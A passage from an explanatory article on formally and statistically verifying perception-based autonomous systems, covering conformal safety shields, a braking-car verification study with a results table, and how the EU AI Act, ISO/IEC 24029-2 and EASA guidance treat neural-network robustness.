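The paper also discusses verifying the network itself, and concludes that "it is unknown how to relate these (partial) DNN guarantees to strong guarantees" about the whole system. Păsăreanu and Mangal, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the 2023 defence of certification, so some defenders of certification acknowledge this gap too.

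Other methods put a statistical limit on perception errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) had a network return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They used labelled images to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95% or 99%. A shield then allows an action only if it is safe enough for every state in the set.

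Unlike a robustness certificate, this guarantee is about the true state. It requires new pictures to come from the same source as the labelled ones, which is doubtful once the shield influences where the vehicle goes. Scarbro's group leave a proof that covers this effect to future work. In a simulated taxiing task, larger sets made failures rarer but more often left the vehicle with no permitted action.

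The proved limit on the probability of failure applies only to a vehicle with perfect perception, and it weakens quickly over time. If each permitted action may carry a risk of up to 10%, the limit after 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

Cleaveland and colleagues use ranges of probabilities to model how often an object detector sees an obstacle. The ranges allow for the limited number of test pictures and for differences between distances, such as 20 and 25 metres, that simpler models treat as the same. With high probability, the result does not overstate the system's safety. They tested the method on automatic braking in a driving simulator, with YOLO11 as the detector. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also combines statistical limits on perception errors with exact calculations for the known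 parts of a system, and lets the limits vary with the system's state.

### Proofs that include the pictures

The methods above avoid reasoning about individual images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes them in the analysis by replacing the camera with a small network that generates an image for any given state and lighting. Its main example is a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from each image, and a controller sets the brakes.

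The analysis divides the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the verifier tries to prove that the car stops in time for every picture the drawing network can produce. It uses the same kind of bound propagation as robustness certificates, but tracks both the car's true distance and the network's estimate of it. Because every picture is generated from a known distance, the proof can take into account how far the estimate is from the true value.

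| Pictures | Cells proved safe | Cells shown to be unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The perception network's errors probably do not cause most of the unsafe cells. At full braking, the car in the model slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. On these figures, a crash is unavoidable in roughly 3,150 of the 10,000 cells, even with perfect perception.

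An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved, so this is rapid progress. The verifier has so far analysed only three of the unresolved colour cells. However, the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and come from a simulator. The complete greyscale result also relies on an older drawing network that reproduces the scene poorly. Its similarity to the simulator's pictures is 0.449, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.823 for the new colour model. Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantees hold for the drawing network, and that no formal guarantee relates it to a camera.

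The need for a proof can also influence the choice of network. For the colour pictures, Akinwande's group replaced the original perception network with a simpler one. In a separate comparison with a limit of 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with one of the original type and size. But the larger network's average error in estimating distance was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler one. A developer might therefore have to choose between a network that estimates distance more accurately and one that allows more cells to be proved safe.

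### Standards and regulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers have to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and faults and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article does not require robustness certificates. A certificate could serve as evidence about adversarial examples, but it cannot replace the accuracy figures.

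The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to use formal methods, including the verifiers discussed here, to assess the robustness of neural networks. One of its criteria is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies over a stated domain. Like local robustness, stability can be assessed without knowing the true label.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that sets objectives for the stability and robustness of a trained model. It sets separate objectives for the data, including that they are representative and correctly labelled. An applicant could therefore use certificates for the stability objective but would need other evidence for the data. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in their 2023 report *ForMuLA*. Its example is a network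 that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing, so the report does not test how certificates would support a claim about what is in a camera image.
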